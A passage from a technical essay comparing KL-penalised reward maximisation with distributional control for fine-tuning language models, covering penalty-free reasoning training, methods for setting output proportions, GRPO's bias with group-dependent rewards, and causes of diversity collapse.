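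The two versions of REINFORCE failed in different ways. With φ(x) as the reward, the examples differ from each other but repeat words within a sentence, because many strings satisfy the classifier and the reward does not favour the fluent ones. With P(x), the model wrote the same fluent sentence every time, because a(x)φ(x) is usually highest for a single sequence. In the five-output example, always producing output 2 gives an average P(x) of 0.22, while the filtered distribution gives 0.18. Including the reference model in the score therefore rewards fluency but not variety, since the objective is still linear in π. A KL penalty adds a log π(x) term, which makes an output less valuable as the model produces it more often. Even so, two sentences made up 80% of the penalised model's samples here.

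Across all 17 constraints, REINFORCE on φ(x) soon reached the maximum reward but moved very far from GPT-2. The penalised model satisfied the constraints slightly more often than distributional control did, but its outputs were less varied and its training was less stable. Distributional control stayed closest to GPT-2 and had the best diversity scores overall.

These tasks made degeneration easy. A word search or a sentiment classifier accepts a lot of bad text, and GPT-2 generated text without prompts, so it could produce the same sentence every time and still satisfy a constraint.

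### Strong models trained without a penalty

Reasoning tasks make this kind of collapse harder, because each prompt poses a different problem and gibberish rarely ends in the right answer. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops the KL penalty on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning moves far from its initial distribution, so restricting it is unnecessary. Training raised the base model Qwen2.5-32B from near 0% to 50% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. DeepSeek had reached 47% with the same base model and twice as many training steps.

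*Magistral* (2025), on Mistral's first reasoning models, gives two reasons for removing the penalty. The model diverges substantially under GRPO even with it, and keeping a copy of the reference model requires computation. Reinforcement learning alone raised Mistral Medium 3's AIME score by nearly 50%. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports that the penalty also held back test results in multi-stage training. Dymetman cites the Dr. GRPO and DAPO papers as also advocating its removal, which has remained common. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026), for instance, uses DAPO's objective as its baseline.

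These results show that reward maximisation without a penalty does not always ruin a model. But some of the same projects ran into the problems that Korbak and colleagues would expect, and they still needed ways to preserve variety. In the first runs for *DAPO*, entropy fell quickly and some groups of answers to the same prompt were nearly identical. The researchers traced this partly to PPO's clipping. With ε = 0.2, the incentive to raise a token's probability from 0.01 ends at 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1. They raised the upper limit to 1.28 times the old probability to give rare tokens more room, and entropy stayed higher. Mistral adopted the same change. The Skywork researchers found that faster loss of entropy generally went with poorer test results, so they adjusted training to keep entropy above a chosen level.

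### What else keeps a model close

On-policy sampling, which trains the model on its own current outputs, is one of several features of training that act as anchors even when β is 0. Training cannot reinforce an output that the model never produces, so probability tends to move among outputs the model is already reasonably likely to produce.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measured how well models keep their other skills when trained without a penalty for moving away from the reference model. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, using GRPO with a 0/1 reward, and trained other copies on fixed example answers to the same prompts. As the GRPO models improved at the new task, their scores on six other benchmarks hardly changed. The copies trained on example answers lost far more for the same improvement.

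How much a model forgot depended mainly on how far it had moved. Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL(a‖π) on prompts from the new task, and a curve based on this number explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. It explained 96% in a small image task, where a network had to identify handwritten digits as even or odd and any digit of the right parity counted as correct. In this task, they could calculate the perfectly accurate distribution closest to the original network, which is the filtered distribution for each image. A network that learned from labels drawn from this distribution forgot less than one trained by reinforcement learning. On this evidence, on-policy reward maximisation preserves skills because it stays near the filtered distribution, and aiming at that distribution directly works better where possible.

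Shenfeld and colleagues argue that on-policy training tends toward the solution with the smallest divergence from the original model. In the five-output example, this is roughly true at first but less so as the pass rate rises. The trained model's divergence from the reference is 10% above the minimum at a 90% pass rate and 42% above it at 99%. Short runs and small updates therefore also help keep the model close to the reference.

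Reusing data weakens the effect of on-policy sampling. In Skywork's experiments, making more updates from each batch sped up the loss of entropy and generally worsened test results. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, methods without regularisation rely on clipping and dynamic sampling for stability. Dynamic sampling discards prompts that the model always or never solves. Clipping and dynamic sampling can slow the model's drift, but neither limits how far it eventually moves.

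One compromise is to keep a weak penalty and update the reference model during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), from NVIDIA, does this with a method that other papers call ProRL. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours with β at 0.0001. The penalty came to dominate the updates as training went on, so they periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the trained model. Performance rose by 14.7% on mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. They suggest that dropping the penalty suits base models, but that their model could already write coherent chains of reasoning and benefited from staying close to its starting point.

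In theory, renewing the reference once has the same effect as halving β, because the second stage multiplies a(x) exp(r(x)/β) by exp(r(x)/β) again. The passing outputs would keep their proportions relative to one another. In practice, any variety accidentally lost in the previous stage is also missing from the renewed reference, and the penalty then discourages the model from recovering it.

### Fluency, other skills and variety

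Whether a model stays fluent depends mostly on what the reward covers. A check on the final answer screens out most, but not all, broken text. *DAPO* reports gibberish and repeated words in very long answers. Even with its weak penalty, NVIDIA's model began repeating answers and failing to stop in its third training run.

The language of the reasoning can drift too. In early experiments for *Magistral*, the model often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words, as DeepSeek's R1-Zero had. The text was coherent but unpleasant for users, and a check on the final answer does not penalise the mixing. Mistral translated a tenth of the English problems into six languages and added a reward of 0.1 when the problem, reasoning and answer were all in the same language. This nearly eliminated the mixing without hurting performance. NVIDIA likewise penalised answers that did not stop properly. Developers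 can repair such faults once they notice them, but an anchor also discourages faults that nobody has noticed yet.

The evidence on other skills is more reassuring. It includes Shenfeld and colleagues' results and Mistral's report that training on text alone maintained or improved its model's ability to understand images, follow instructions and call software functions. Developers who want to protect a skill may do best to apply the anchor outside the training task. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026), researchers trained a model to judge texts against whole sets of rules. They set GRPO's β to 0 on prompts for that task and added a penalty on KL(a‖π) on prompts about individual rules, where they wanted the model to behave as before.

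Loss of variety is the best-supported part of the prediction, although falling entropy alone is not enough to show it. Huang and colleagues show that entropy can fall because a model makes fewer mistakes, since wrong answers are usually more varied than right ones. Suppose a model's wrong answers have an entropy of 60 nats and its right answers have an entropy of 20. If accuracy rises from 30% to 80%, overall entropy falls from about 48 to 28, even though the right answers are as varied as before.

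Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is a more direct test, because extra attempts help only if they differ. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO for 20 passes through MATH, a set of competition problems. Without a penalty, the model did better on problems similar to its training data, but its pass@k collapsed on Apex2025, a much harder set. A model this small probably solves few of the hardest problems either way, so the result may depend on a handful of them. The collapse still fits the theory, because rare outputs disappear first and a hard problem may need a kind of solution that the model rarely writes.

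Huang and colleagues' remedy, conditional KL regularisation, penalises a model only for changing the reference model's proportions among correct answers. In the five-output example, the penalty is zero for the filtered distribution and every tilted one, because they all preserve those proportions, and 0.82 for a model that always produces output 2. In their experiments, a conditional penalty with a coefficient of 1 preserved the variety of correct answers about as well as an ordinary KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.3, and it consistently allowed higher accuracy. Much of the loss in reward under an ordinary penalty may therefore come from discouraging the shift from wrong answers to right ones, which is the change the developer wants.

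## Can a reward make a set proportion of outputs have a property?

A reward can make half of a model's biographies be about women if it is combined with a KL penalty, even though there is no obvious score to give any one biography. Khalifa and colleagues argue that methods based on scoring individual outputs cannot enforce such a requirement, and Korbak and colleagues write that in reward maximisation it "cannot be defined". They are right about a fixed reward when no KL penalty anchors the model to its original distribution, but adding the penalty makes the requirement enforceable.

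### Where a fixed reward fails

Suppose every biography of a woman earns a reward of u and every other biography earns v. If a share s of the biographies are about women, the average reward is su + (1 − s)v, which is linear in s. The average is highest when s is 100% if u is larger, and when s is 0% if v is larger. If u and v are equal, every share gives the same average.

Giving different rewards to different biographies of women doesn't help. If a model that writes about women 50% of the time achieves the highest possible average reward, everything it writes must earn the maximum reward. It could stop writing about women, or stop writing about men, and its average would stay the same. So no fixed reward makes 50% the only best proportion. A developer could stop training when the share passes 50% on its way to 100%, but then the stopping rule, not the reward, sets the proportion.

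A KL penalty makes the objective nonlinear. With β at 1 and a reward of λ·φ(x), the best solution is exactly the target of distributional control, for any number of features. If 7.4% of the reference model's biographies are of women, a reward of 2.53 for each biography of a woman and 0 for the rest therefore gives a 50% share at the optimum. The approaches differ in that the developer derives λ from the desired share in distributional control, whereas in ordinary penalised training the share results from a β picked by convention or trial and error.

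### Choosing β from a desired pass rate

For a pass-or-fail reward, β is 1/λ, so Dymetman's weights for a 90% pass rate can be converted directly into penalties. The last column of the table shows the results if the developer instead uses the same β for all three models.

| Reference pass rate | β needed for 90% | Pass rate of the best solution at β = 0.455 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.23 | 50% |
| 50% | 0.455 | 90% |
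| 90% | infinite | 98.8% |

An infinite β gives the reward no influence, which is correct for a model that already passes 90% of the time. If the reference model passed more often than the goal, λ would have to be negative, and no positive β would bring the pass rate down to the goal.

Dymetman notes that developers could update their estimate of the reference pass rate during training. Errors in λ matter most for shares near 50%. If λ were 10% too high, the biography target would contain 56% women.

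### The biography and profession experiments

Khalifa and colleagues tested several target proportions on their biography model in 2020. They first aimed for 50% of the biographies to be about women, then set targets for four professions at once.

| Test | Feature | Reference model | Goal | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One constraint | women | 7.4% | 50% | 36.7% |
| Four constraints | art | 10.9% | 40% | 31.6% |
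| | science | 1.5% | 40% | 20.1% |
| | business | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
| | sports | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |

These figures come from the paper's table. Its text gives slightly different ones for women (35.6%) and science (20.3%).

Four hybrid tests required every biography to be about one profession and half of them to be about women.

| Profession | Share in the reference model | After training (goal 100%) | Women after training (goal 50%) |
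|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 17.5% | 92.9% | 31.9% |
| Art | 11.4% | 88.6% | 36.6% |
| Business | 10.1% | 82.4% | 37.7% |
| Science | 1.2% | 74.7% | 28.8% |

Every share moved in the right direction, often by a lot, but most stayed well short of the target. Khalifa and colleagues overstate the result when they say that the hybrid tests increased each feature by "just the right amount". The rarer the profession was at the start, the further its final share was from 100%.

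Some of the shortfall may come from the targets, because the tolerance in the search for λ lets them miss a goal by up to ten percentage points. Science missed its 40% goal by twenty points, so at least half of that gap must have come from training, ignoring sampling error.

Khalifa and colleagues also ran only their own method on these tasks. Korbak and colleagues later left reward maximisation out of their own distributional tests because, they said, its objective "is not equipped to handle them". A KL-penalised run with a reward of 2.53 per biography of a woman would have been a fair comparison. These results therefore show that distributional control can shift proportions, but they don't show that rewards can't.

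### Adjusting λ during training

The weights λ are Lagrange multipliers, the standard device for optimising one quantity while holding another at a set value. For the biographies, the problem is to minimise KL(π‖a) while keeping the share of women at 50%. The method combines the two into

L = KL(π‖a) − λ × (share of women − 0.5)

For a fixed λ, minimising L is the same as KL-penalised training with a reward of λ per biography of a woman. But λ doesn't have to stay fixed. After each round of training, the developer can measure the current share and update

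λ ← λ + η × (0.5 − current share)

where η is a step size. Suppose η is 2, λ starts at 0, and the model reaches its best solution in every round. The share of women then goes from 7.4% to 16%, 27%, 37%, 43% and 47%, and λ approaches 2.53 without anyone having calculated it. In practice, developers usually alternate small updates to the model with small updates to λ. If the requirement is a limit rather than an exact value, λ falls to zero when the model is comfortably within the limit. Safe RLHF, a method that researchers at Peking University published in 2023, uses such a multiplier to maximise helpfulness while limiting an average harmfulness score.

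The main advantage of a multiplier is that it can correct for imperfect training. Khalifa and colleagues fixed λ in advance, so it didn't change when the share of women stalled at 36.7%. A multiplier would have kept rising as long as the share was below 50%. It might then have ended above 2.53, which would have set a target of more than 50% women to compensate for the model falling short. But a multiplier can overshoot if the model responds slowly.

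Without the KL anchor, the best share is 100% when λ is positive and 0% when λ is negative, so the two updates tend to make the share oscillate around the target instead of settling there.

### A penalty version and a reward version

Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, start from the same problem of finding the closest model with the required averages. They offer two ways to solve it. CGM-relax replaces the requirement with a penalty for missing it:

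loss = (share − goal)² + β × KL(π‖a)

With several features, the squared errors are added. At any moment, the first term has the same effect as a reward of 2 × (goal − share) for each biography of a woman. This reward shrinks as the share approaches 50%, while the KL penalty still pulls the model toward the original, so the share settles below the goal. At the optimum, the share is 39.5% with β = 0.1 and 48.8% with β = 0.01. A Lagrange multiplier avoids this shortfall because it accumulates past errors and can stay at 2.53 after the error reaches zero.

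Squared error measured on a batch overstates the model's own error on average, because it includes sampling variance. If a model writes about women exactly half the time, as intended, most batches of ten outputs will not contain exactly five about women. The squared error of these batches averages 0.025, the same as if the model were about 16 percentage points off target. Smith and colleagues subtract an estimate of this sampling variance.

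CGM-reward first finds λ by reweighting samples from the reference model, as Khalifa and colleagues do. It then trains with λ·φ(x) as the reward and a KL penalty at β = 1. This method has the same target distribution as distributional control, but it minimises the reverse KL divergence instead of the forward KL divergence. The biography experiments lacked this comparison.

Smith and colleagues tested both versions on Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google model with nine billion parameters, which wrote short children's stories about characters with a given profession. Only 18% of its stories about lawyers featured a woman, although 41% of American lawyers were women in 2024. A detector scored each story 1 for a female character, −1 for a male one and 0 if the gender was unclear, and the goal was an average of 0 for every profession. (A model could also reach 0 by leaving every character's gender unclear,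 but that would usually take it far from the reference.)

This task needs a separate λ for each profession. If 18% of lawyers and 90% of nurses were women and the rest men, a reward for female characters would need a λ of 1.52 to balance the lawyers and −2.20 to balance the nurses.

Asking for equal numbers in the prompt helped but left a substantial imbalance. Training helped more:

- CGM-reward came slightly closer to parity than Khalifa and colleagues' method at the same distance from the original model. The difference was small but statistically significant.
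- CGM-relax left less than a third of the imbalance that Khalifa and colleagues' method did, but moved further from the original model. Even its least restrained version changed token log-probabilities by less than 0.01 on average, and the sample stories were no worse.

On this evidence, a reward on single outputs can set proportions at least as well as the method designed to do so, provided someone has calculated the right λ. The learned balance did not always carry over to new prompts. Of six professions left out of training, outputs became significantly more balanced for four and less balanced for two.

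CGM-reward fails when there are many constraints. Smith and colleagues showed this in a simulation with a simple image-style generator, where each of k independent features appeared half the time and the goal was to raise them all to 80%. Beyond about 30 features, there was usually no solution for λ, even with 100,000 samples. With 30 features, outputs from the target distribution have 24 of them on average, but only about 70 of the 100,000 samples would have at least 24. With 50 features, the target average is 40, and about one sample would have at least that many. Reweighting can only mix outputs that are in the sample, so with enough features no set of weights gives the right averages.

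CGM-relax does not need to find λ, and it removed most of the error with as many as 1,000 constraints. It did better than CGM-reward even when Smith and colleagues supplied the exact λ. They suggest trying CGM-reward first, because it needs no search over β, and switching to CGM-relax if the results are poor. Neither version works well for very rare features. In a simulation where the goal was to halve a feature's frequency, both removed 80–90% of the error when the feature started at 1%, but only about half when it started at 0.1%.

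### Rewarding under-represented categories

MaD-RL, the method of Kulkarni and colleagues, sorts outputs into categories and rewards outputs from categories that are too rare. Let t be a category's target share and s the share the model currently produces. Kulkarni and colleagues choose a measure of the distance between the target and current shares, and reward each output by how much a small increase in its category's share would reduce that distance. The reward is minus the derivative of the distance with respect to s, plus a constant that makes it zero when s = t.

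| Distance | Minus its derivative | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Squared difference, ½ Σ (s − t)² | t − s | t − s |
| Forward KL, Σ t log(t/s) | t/s | t/s − 1 |
| Reverse KL, Σ s log(s/t) | log(t/s) − 1 | log(t/s) |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | ½ log(m/s) | ½ log(m/s) |

In the last row, m is the average of s and t. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of two KL divergences, the target's from m and the model's from m. It is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69). For an equal split between categories, the squared-difference reward matches the frequency term in GAPO, a 2025 method by Oron Anschel and colleagues that encourages a model to cover all valid answers evenly.

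Training estimates s from a group of answers to the same prompt. Suppose a model writes 16 solutions to a maths problem, and the target is for 20% of solutions to be in each of five languages.

| Language | Solutions | Squared difference | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8 | −0.30 | −0.60 | −0.92 | −0.18 |
| Chinese | 4 | −0.05 | −0.20 | −0.22 | −0.05 |
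| Spanish | 2 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Hindi | 1 | 0.14 | 2.20 | 1.16 | 0.37 |
| French | 1 | 0.14 | 2.20 | 1.16 | 0.37 |

All four rewards favour the same languages, but they differ widely in how much they reward rare ones. The squared-difference reward can never exceed the target share of 0.20, while the forward KL reward grows without limit as a language becomes rarer. None of them can bring back a language that is missing from the group, because the group contains no solution in that language to reward. A developer who cares only about the overall mix, rather than the mix for each prompt, can count categories across a batch of prompts instead.

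The solutions also have to be correct. Kulkarni and colleagues combine the two goals either by adding them,

reward = α × correctness + (1 − α) × category reward

or by multiplying, so that the category reward only adjusts the score of correct solutions. With forward KL and α at 0.8, a correct English solution in this group earns 0.68 and a wrong Hindi one earns 0.44. At α = 0.55, the lowest value in the experiments, they earn 0.28 and 0.99. The wrong answer then gets the higher reward because of its language. With the multiplied version, it would get nothing.

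### Fit and accuracy

Kulkarni and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K (primary school level) and MATH (competition level), and on programming problems from CodeContests. The categories were English, Chinese, Spanish, Hindi and French for maths, and Python, C++, Java, Go and JavaScript for programming. They ran every setting with three random seeds and a KL penalty of 0.04.

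After the initial training on examples, the models used all five languages about equally. Training on correctness alone then made them concentrate on one language, which was Chinese on GSM8K, Spanish on MATH and mostly Python on CodeContests. A correctness reward does not specify a language, so small advantages or chance can determine which one the model favours.

The two targets were an equal split and a "peaked" split, which excluded two languages (either English and Chinese or Python and C++) and divided the outputs equally among the other three. The table gives the share of problems solved in one attempt, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the peaked target for two of the rewards. The MaD-RL figures are medians over runs that added the two goals together. The accuracy ranges cover all four rewards and both targets.

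| Problems | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, MaD-RL | Divergence, reverse KL reward | Divergence, squared-difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.7% | 80.2–84.0% | 0.0064 | 0.0218 |
| MATH | 46.7% | 38.1–45.4% | 0.0065 | 0.0291 |
| CodeContests | 37.9% | 31.7–35.2% | 0.0059 | 0.0949 |

If the three permitted programming languages were evenly balanced, a divergence of 0.0949 would mean that about a quarter of the programs were still in Python or C++, while 0.0059 would mean less than 2% were. The equal split was easier to achieve, and all four rewards brought the divergence below 0.008 on both maths sets. A divergence of 0.008 is roughly what results when one language has 28%, another has 12% and the rest have 20% each.

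Reverse KL gave the closest fit in five of the six combinations of problems and targets, but forward KL did best in a simpler test where the model only had to pick one of five equally valid answers. The weight on correctness affected the fit about as much as the choice of reward did. The clearest result is that the squared-difference reward, and with it GAPO's approach, is usually the weakest. It gave the worst fit on all three peaked targets.

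Training for the set proportions gave accuracy 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points lower than training on correctness alone. At least part of this gap comes from the target itself. Before reinforcement learning, the programming model solved 46.5% of the problems it answered in C++ and 15.1% of those it answered in Go, so a target that requires more Go and less C++ makes high accuracy harder to reach. Accuracy after training for the proportions ranged from 0.2 points lower to 10.4 points higher than before reinforcement learning.

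In some runs, a required language falls below 2% of outputs. Once every solution in a group is in the same language, they all get the same category reward. GRPO cancels that reward when it subtracts the group average, so nothing pushes the model back towards the missing languages.

### When answers compete with their own group

The same subtraction defeats an even simpler idea, which is to score a whole group by how well it matches the target and give that score to every answer. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, point out that all the advantages are then zero. They instead reward each answer by

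2 × (target share − share among the other answers)

so an answer does not count towards its own frequency. They worked with models that can describe a distribution correctly but not sample from it. When asked to flip a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, a small Qwen model gave heads a probability of 67.8%. Training reduced this to 4.1%, a large improvement that is still eight times too high.

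A more serious problem is that subtracting the group average can change what the model is trained to do. The subtraction is normally harmless because one answer's reward does not depend on the other answers. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that this no longer holds when the reward depends on the whole group. Each answer then affects the other answers' rewards, and a correct update would count this effect in full. GRPO counts it with the opposite sign and a weight of 1/(K − 1), where K is the group size, so the update favours answers that lower the others' rewards.

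For example, suppose 60% of people in a survey say yes and 40% say no, and GRPO is used to train a model to answer in the same proportions, with two sampled answers per question. Each answer's reward is twice its target share, minus 1 if the other answer is the same. The average reward is highest when the model matches the survey. But if both answers are the same, they get the same reward and GRPO makes no update. If they differ, yes gets 1.2 and no gets 0.8, so GRPO makes yes more probable. Every update therefore favours yes, and the model ends up always saying yes.

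Gao and colleagues observed this collapse when they trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer survey questions as a random adult from a given country would. They measured the squared distance between the model's answers and the real ones on 510 new questions.

| Training method | Two answers per question | Eight answers per question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| GRPO | 0.491 | 0.179 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.077 |

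Team-GRPO corrects GRPO by crediting each answer with the change it makes to the group's average reward. Plain REINFORCE, which has no baseline, reached 0.131, so with two answers per question, using no baseline was far better than using GRPO's group average.

The size of the distortion depends on the reward. For MaD-RL's squared-difference reward with groups of 16, the same kind of calculation gives only a slight bias. If we ignore the correctness reward and GRPO's other adjustments, outputs would settle at about 61/39 for a 60/40 target and would match an equal target. Kulkarni and colleagues' experiments would not have revealed this bias, because both of their targets divide the outputs equally among the permitted languages.

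### Whether this is still reward maximisation

MaD-RL resembles reward maximisation in that it runs on GRPO and gives every output a reward, but its rewards depend on how often the model produces each category. This dependence adds a term to the gradient of the average reward. The term is zero for a KL penalty, but in general an algorithm that ignores it may not be maximising the average. MaD-RL ignores it by treating each category's measured share as fixed during each update. One can therefore check whether MaD-RL maximises the average for each of its rewards by working out which shares would make that average highest.

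| Reward | Its average over the model's outputs | Where the average is highest |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | minus the reverse KL divergence | at the target |
| Jensen–Shannon | minus half the KL divergence of the model from m | at the target |
| Forward KL | zero for every model that covers the target | nowhere in particular |
| Squared difference | Σ s(t − s) | usually not at the target |

For an 80/20 target, the average squared-difference reward is 0 when the model matches the target and 0.045 when it produces a 65/35 split, so maximising this average would give the wrong proportions. MaD-RL gets them right because it instead reduces the distance between the model's shares and the target shares. The reverse KL reward is the only one of the four for which MaD-RL's update is also the exact gradient of the average reward.

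A related method explicitly separates computing a target distribution from training the model towards it. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (Mohri, Schneider and Wu, 2026) describes training as a game between the model and an auxiliary target distribution over final answers. *Generalized Distributional Alignment Games for Unbiased Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that one step computes the target from a group of sampled answers, for instance by favouring rare ones. An ordinary reinforcement learning step then moves the model towards that target.

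All these methods maximise a reward in the narrow sense that each update treats the scores as fixed and makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Only some of them maximise a reward over a whole training run. CGM-reward does, because its λ never changes and the KL penalty adds no extra term. MaD-RL with forward KL or squared differences is instead distribution matching that uses reinforcement learning techniques. A rising average reward is normally a sign of progress, but with the forward KL reward the average stays at zero throughout training as long as every required category appears, so developers have to track each category's share of outputs.

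## Is diversity lost through the target or through its approximation?

KL-penalised training has a definite target distribution, but models trained this way can lose variety. In Khalifa and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, two sentences made up 80% of the penalised model's samples. The target itself may give nearly all its probability to a few outputs, in which case even perfect training would produce a repetitive model. Alternatively, the target may be varied and training may fail to reproduce it. A developer would have to change the rewards in the first case and the training method in the second.

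### What the direction of the KL divergence changes

KL-penalised training minimises the reverse KL divergence from its target, whereas distributional control minimises the forward KL. Textbooks call the reverse KL mode-seeking and the forward KL mass-covering, a mode being a region of high probability. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show that whether these labels apply depends on how flexible the model is. When they fitted a single bell curve to a target with two peaks, minimising the reverse KL put the curve on one peak, and minimising the forward KL spread it over both peaks and the gap between them. When they used a model with a separate adjustable probability for each outcome, minimising either divergence reproduced both peaks.

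The direction therefore affects the final result only if the model cannot match the target, or if training ends before it does. Both are common with language models.

### Shrinking the penalty

With a pass-or-fail reward, the tilted distribution approaches the filtered one as β shrinks. Dymetman proves that the forward KL between them goes to zero:

KL(filtered‖tilted) = log(1 + ((1 − A)/A) × exp(−1/β))

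where A is the reference model's pass rate. In the five-output example, this is 0.105 at β = 0.455 and 0.00005 at β = 0.1. But the divergence in the other direction, KL(tilted‖filtered), is infinite at every β, because the tilted distribution always leaves some probability on failing outputs. The same is true of any ordinary language model, since it gives every token a nonzero probability. No one can train a model by minimising its reverse KL from the filtered distribution, whereas the forward KL is finite and usable.

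This infinity does not in itself make models repetitive, because developers who use a penalty minimise the divergence from the tilted distribution, which is finite. Dymetman's argument depends on how the penalised objective J ranks two imperfect models:

J(π′) − J(π) = (difference in pass rate) − β × (difference in KL from the reference model)

As β shrinks, any advantage in pass rate eventually outweighs the divergence penalty. Dymetman compares two models over the five outputs. The first passes 93% of the time and keeps the passing outputs in their original proportions. The second passes 98% of the time but produces output 3 88% of the time. Their divergences from the reference model are 0.44 and 1.22, so the second model has the higher J whenever β is below 0.064.

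The filtered distribution ranks above both of them at small β, so the ranking does no harm if the model can reach it, but a network may not be able to. Dymetman cites a 2021 proof by Lin and colleagues that, for some simple checks, no model that writes one token at a time can match the filtered distribution. Producing the same passing output every time is much easier, since the model only has to memorise one next token at each position.

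### A model with 27 possible outputs

Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three tokens, each of which is 0, 1 or 2. A sequence passes if its first and last tokens match, so 9 of the 27 possible sequences do. The reference model bases each token on all earlier ones, and its sequences pass about 35% of the time. The trained model is a bigram model, which bases each token only on the one before it. It has no information about the first token when it generates the third, so it cannot represent the filtered distribution.

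Because there were only 27 sequences, Dymetman could calculate every average exactly, without sampling noise. He trained the bigram model on J for 8,000 steps at each of several penalties.

| β | Entropy (nats) | Most common sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread widely |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%), 020 (1.7%), 010 (0.5%) |
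| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The filtered distribution has an entropy of about 2.0 and gives 49% of its probability to the six passing sequences other than 000, 111 and 222. At small β, the trained model's total variation distance from the filtered distribution was 0.67, although Dymetman found a bigram model at a distance of 0.37. The forward KL was about 6.3, compared with 1.02 for the best bigram model by that measure. Eight other random reference models gave the same pattern.

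However, those better approximations trade pass rate for diversity. The bigram model with the lowest forward KL keeps its outputs varied but passes only 39% of the time, hardly more than the reference model.

The bigram model's limits also explain only part of the collapse. A bigram model that always passes must follow each middle token with one fixed token, since its choice of last token cannot depend on the first. It can produce at most three sequences, one for each middle token, so a perfect pass rate requires dropping at least six of the nine, but not going from three to one. All models that always pass earn the full reward, so J depends only on their divergence from the reference model. Dymetman's figures imply that 000, 111 and 222 make up about 18% of the reference model's outputs. Keeping all three in their original proportions gives a divergence of log(1/0.18), or 1.7, and keeping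 only 000 must give a higher one. Training therefore ended at a solution, always writing 000, that is not the best at any β.

Dymetman repeated the experiment with a trained model that can represent the filtered distribution exactly, and it still collapsed at small β. He suggests that the steep early gains in pass rate move the model towards a single output before it can get near the filtered distribution. Starting from a model already trained with a moderate penalty substantially reduced the collapse. So approximation can fail because the network may be unable to represent the target, or because training may never reach it. Lowering β in stages could help with the second problem but not the first.

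### Targets that are already narrow

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the problem often lies in the target. For KL-penalised training, the relative probability of two outputs in the target is

p(y₁)/p(y₂) = a(y₁)/a(y₂) × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

Suppose the reference model finds two answers equally probable, and a grader scores one 0.90 and the other 0.89. With β at 0.001, a common setting, the gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds in favour of the first answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A model that matched this target perfectly would almost never give the second answer. With β at 0.1, the same gap would multiply the odds by only 1.1.

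*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because the best solution gives every action a nonzero probability. The proof is correct, but a probability of 1 in 22,000 is also nonzero, and at that probability someone who sampled a hundred answers would almost certainly see only one distinct answer.

A higher reward can also compensate for a lower starting probability. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, the reference model makes one output 6.7 times as probable as another, but the first has a reward of 0.75 and the second a reward of 1. The formula gives them equal probability at β = 0.132. The first output is more probable under the target when β is higher, and the second when it is lower. As predicted, the simulated models switched from the first output to the second as β fell from 0.15 to 0.10.

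Replacing the penalty with KL(a‖π), which many people call a forward KL penalty, changes the target as well. The best solution becomes

p(y) = β a(y)/(Λ − r(y))

where Λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the two answers with scores of 0.90 and 0.89, the odds at β = 0.001 are then about 20 to 1 instead of 22,000 to 1. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that training with this penalty does not in general minimise the forward KL from any fixed target, so it is not a version of distributional control. This complicates some of the evidence against the reverse KL. Dymetman cites work by Long Li and colleagues from 2025 in which forward KL and Jensen–Shannon alternatives improved both accuracy and coverage. If they work as penalties, they change what the model is aiming at along with how it gets there.

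### Equal rewards

The reward-gap argument does not apply to a pass-or-fail reward, because all passing outputs have the same score. At every β, the target keeps the reference model's proportions among passing outputs. If one correct answer is 15 times as likely as another under the reference model, it is also 15 times as likely under the target. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure too, since they call a target diverse only if every high-reward output has a high probability.

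That is a reasonable complaint if the aim is to find unusual solutions, but it does not explain why a model becomes less varied than the reference. The abstract of the ICLR version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* claims that the objective itself causes diversity to collapse, whichever algorithm optimises it, including when rewards are equal. This is too strong for equal rewards, since the filtered distribution in the five-output example has an entropy of 1.05, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three outputs.

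One of the paper's own experiments, however, suggests that diversity was lost because training missed its target. GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally. Across several penalties and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs settled on a single answer, usually 1, which the reference model already favoured. By the formula, a model that starts with a 70/30 split should keep it. Unless the reference model almost never answered 2, these runs missed their target. The result fits better with the account of Sinha and colleagues, in which maximising the average reward creates the pressure to collapse and the KL penalty opposes it, but only weakly when β is small.

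### Raising the reward of rare good outputs

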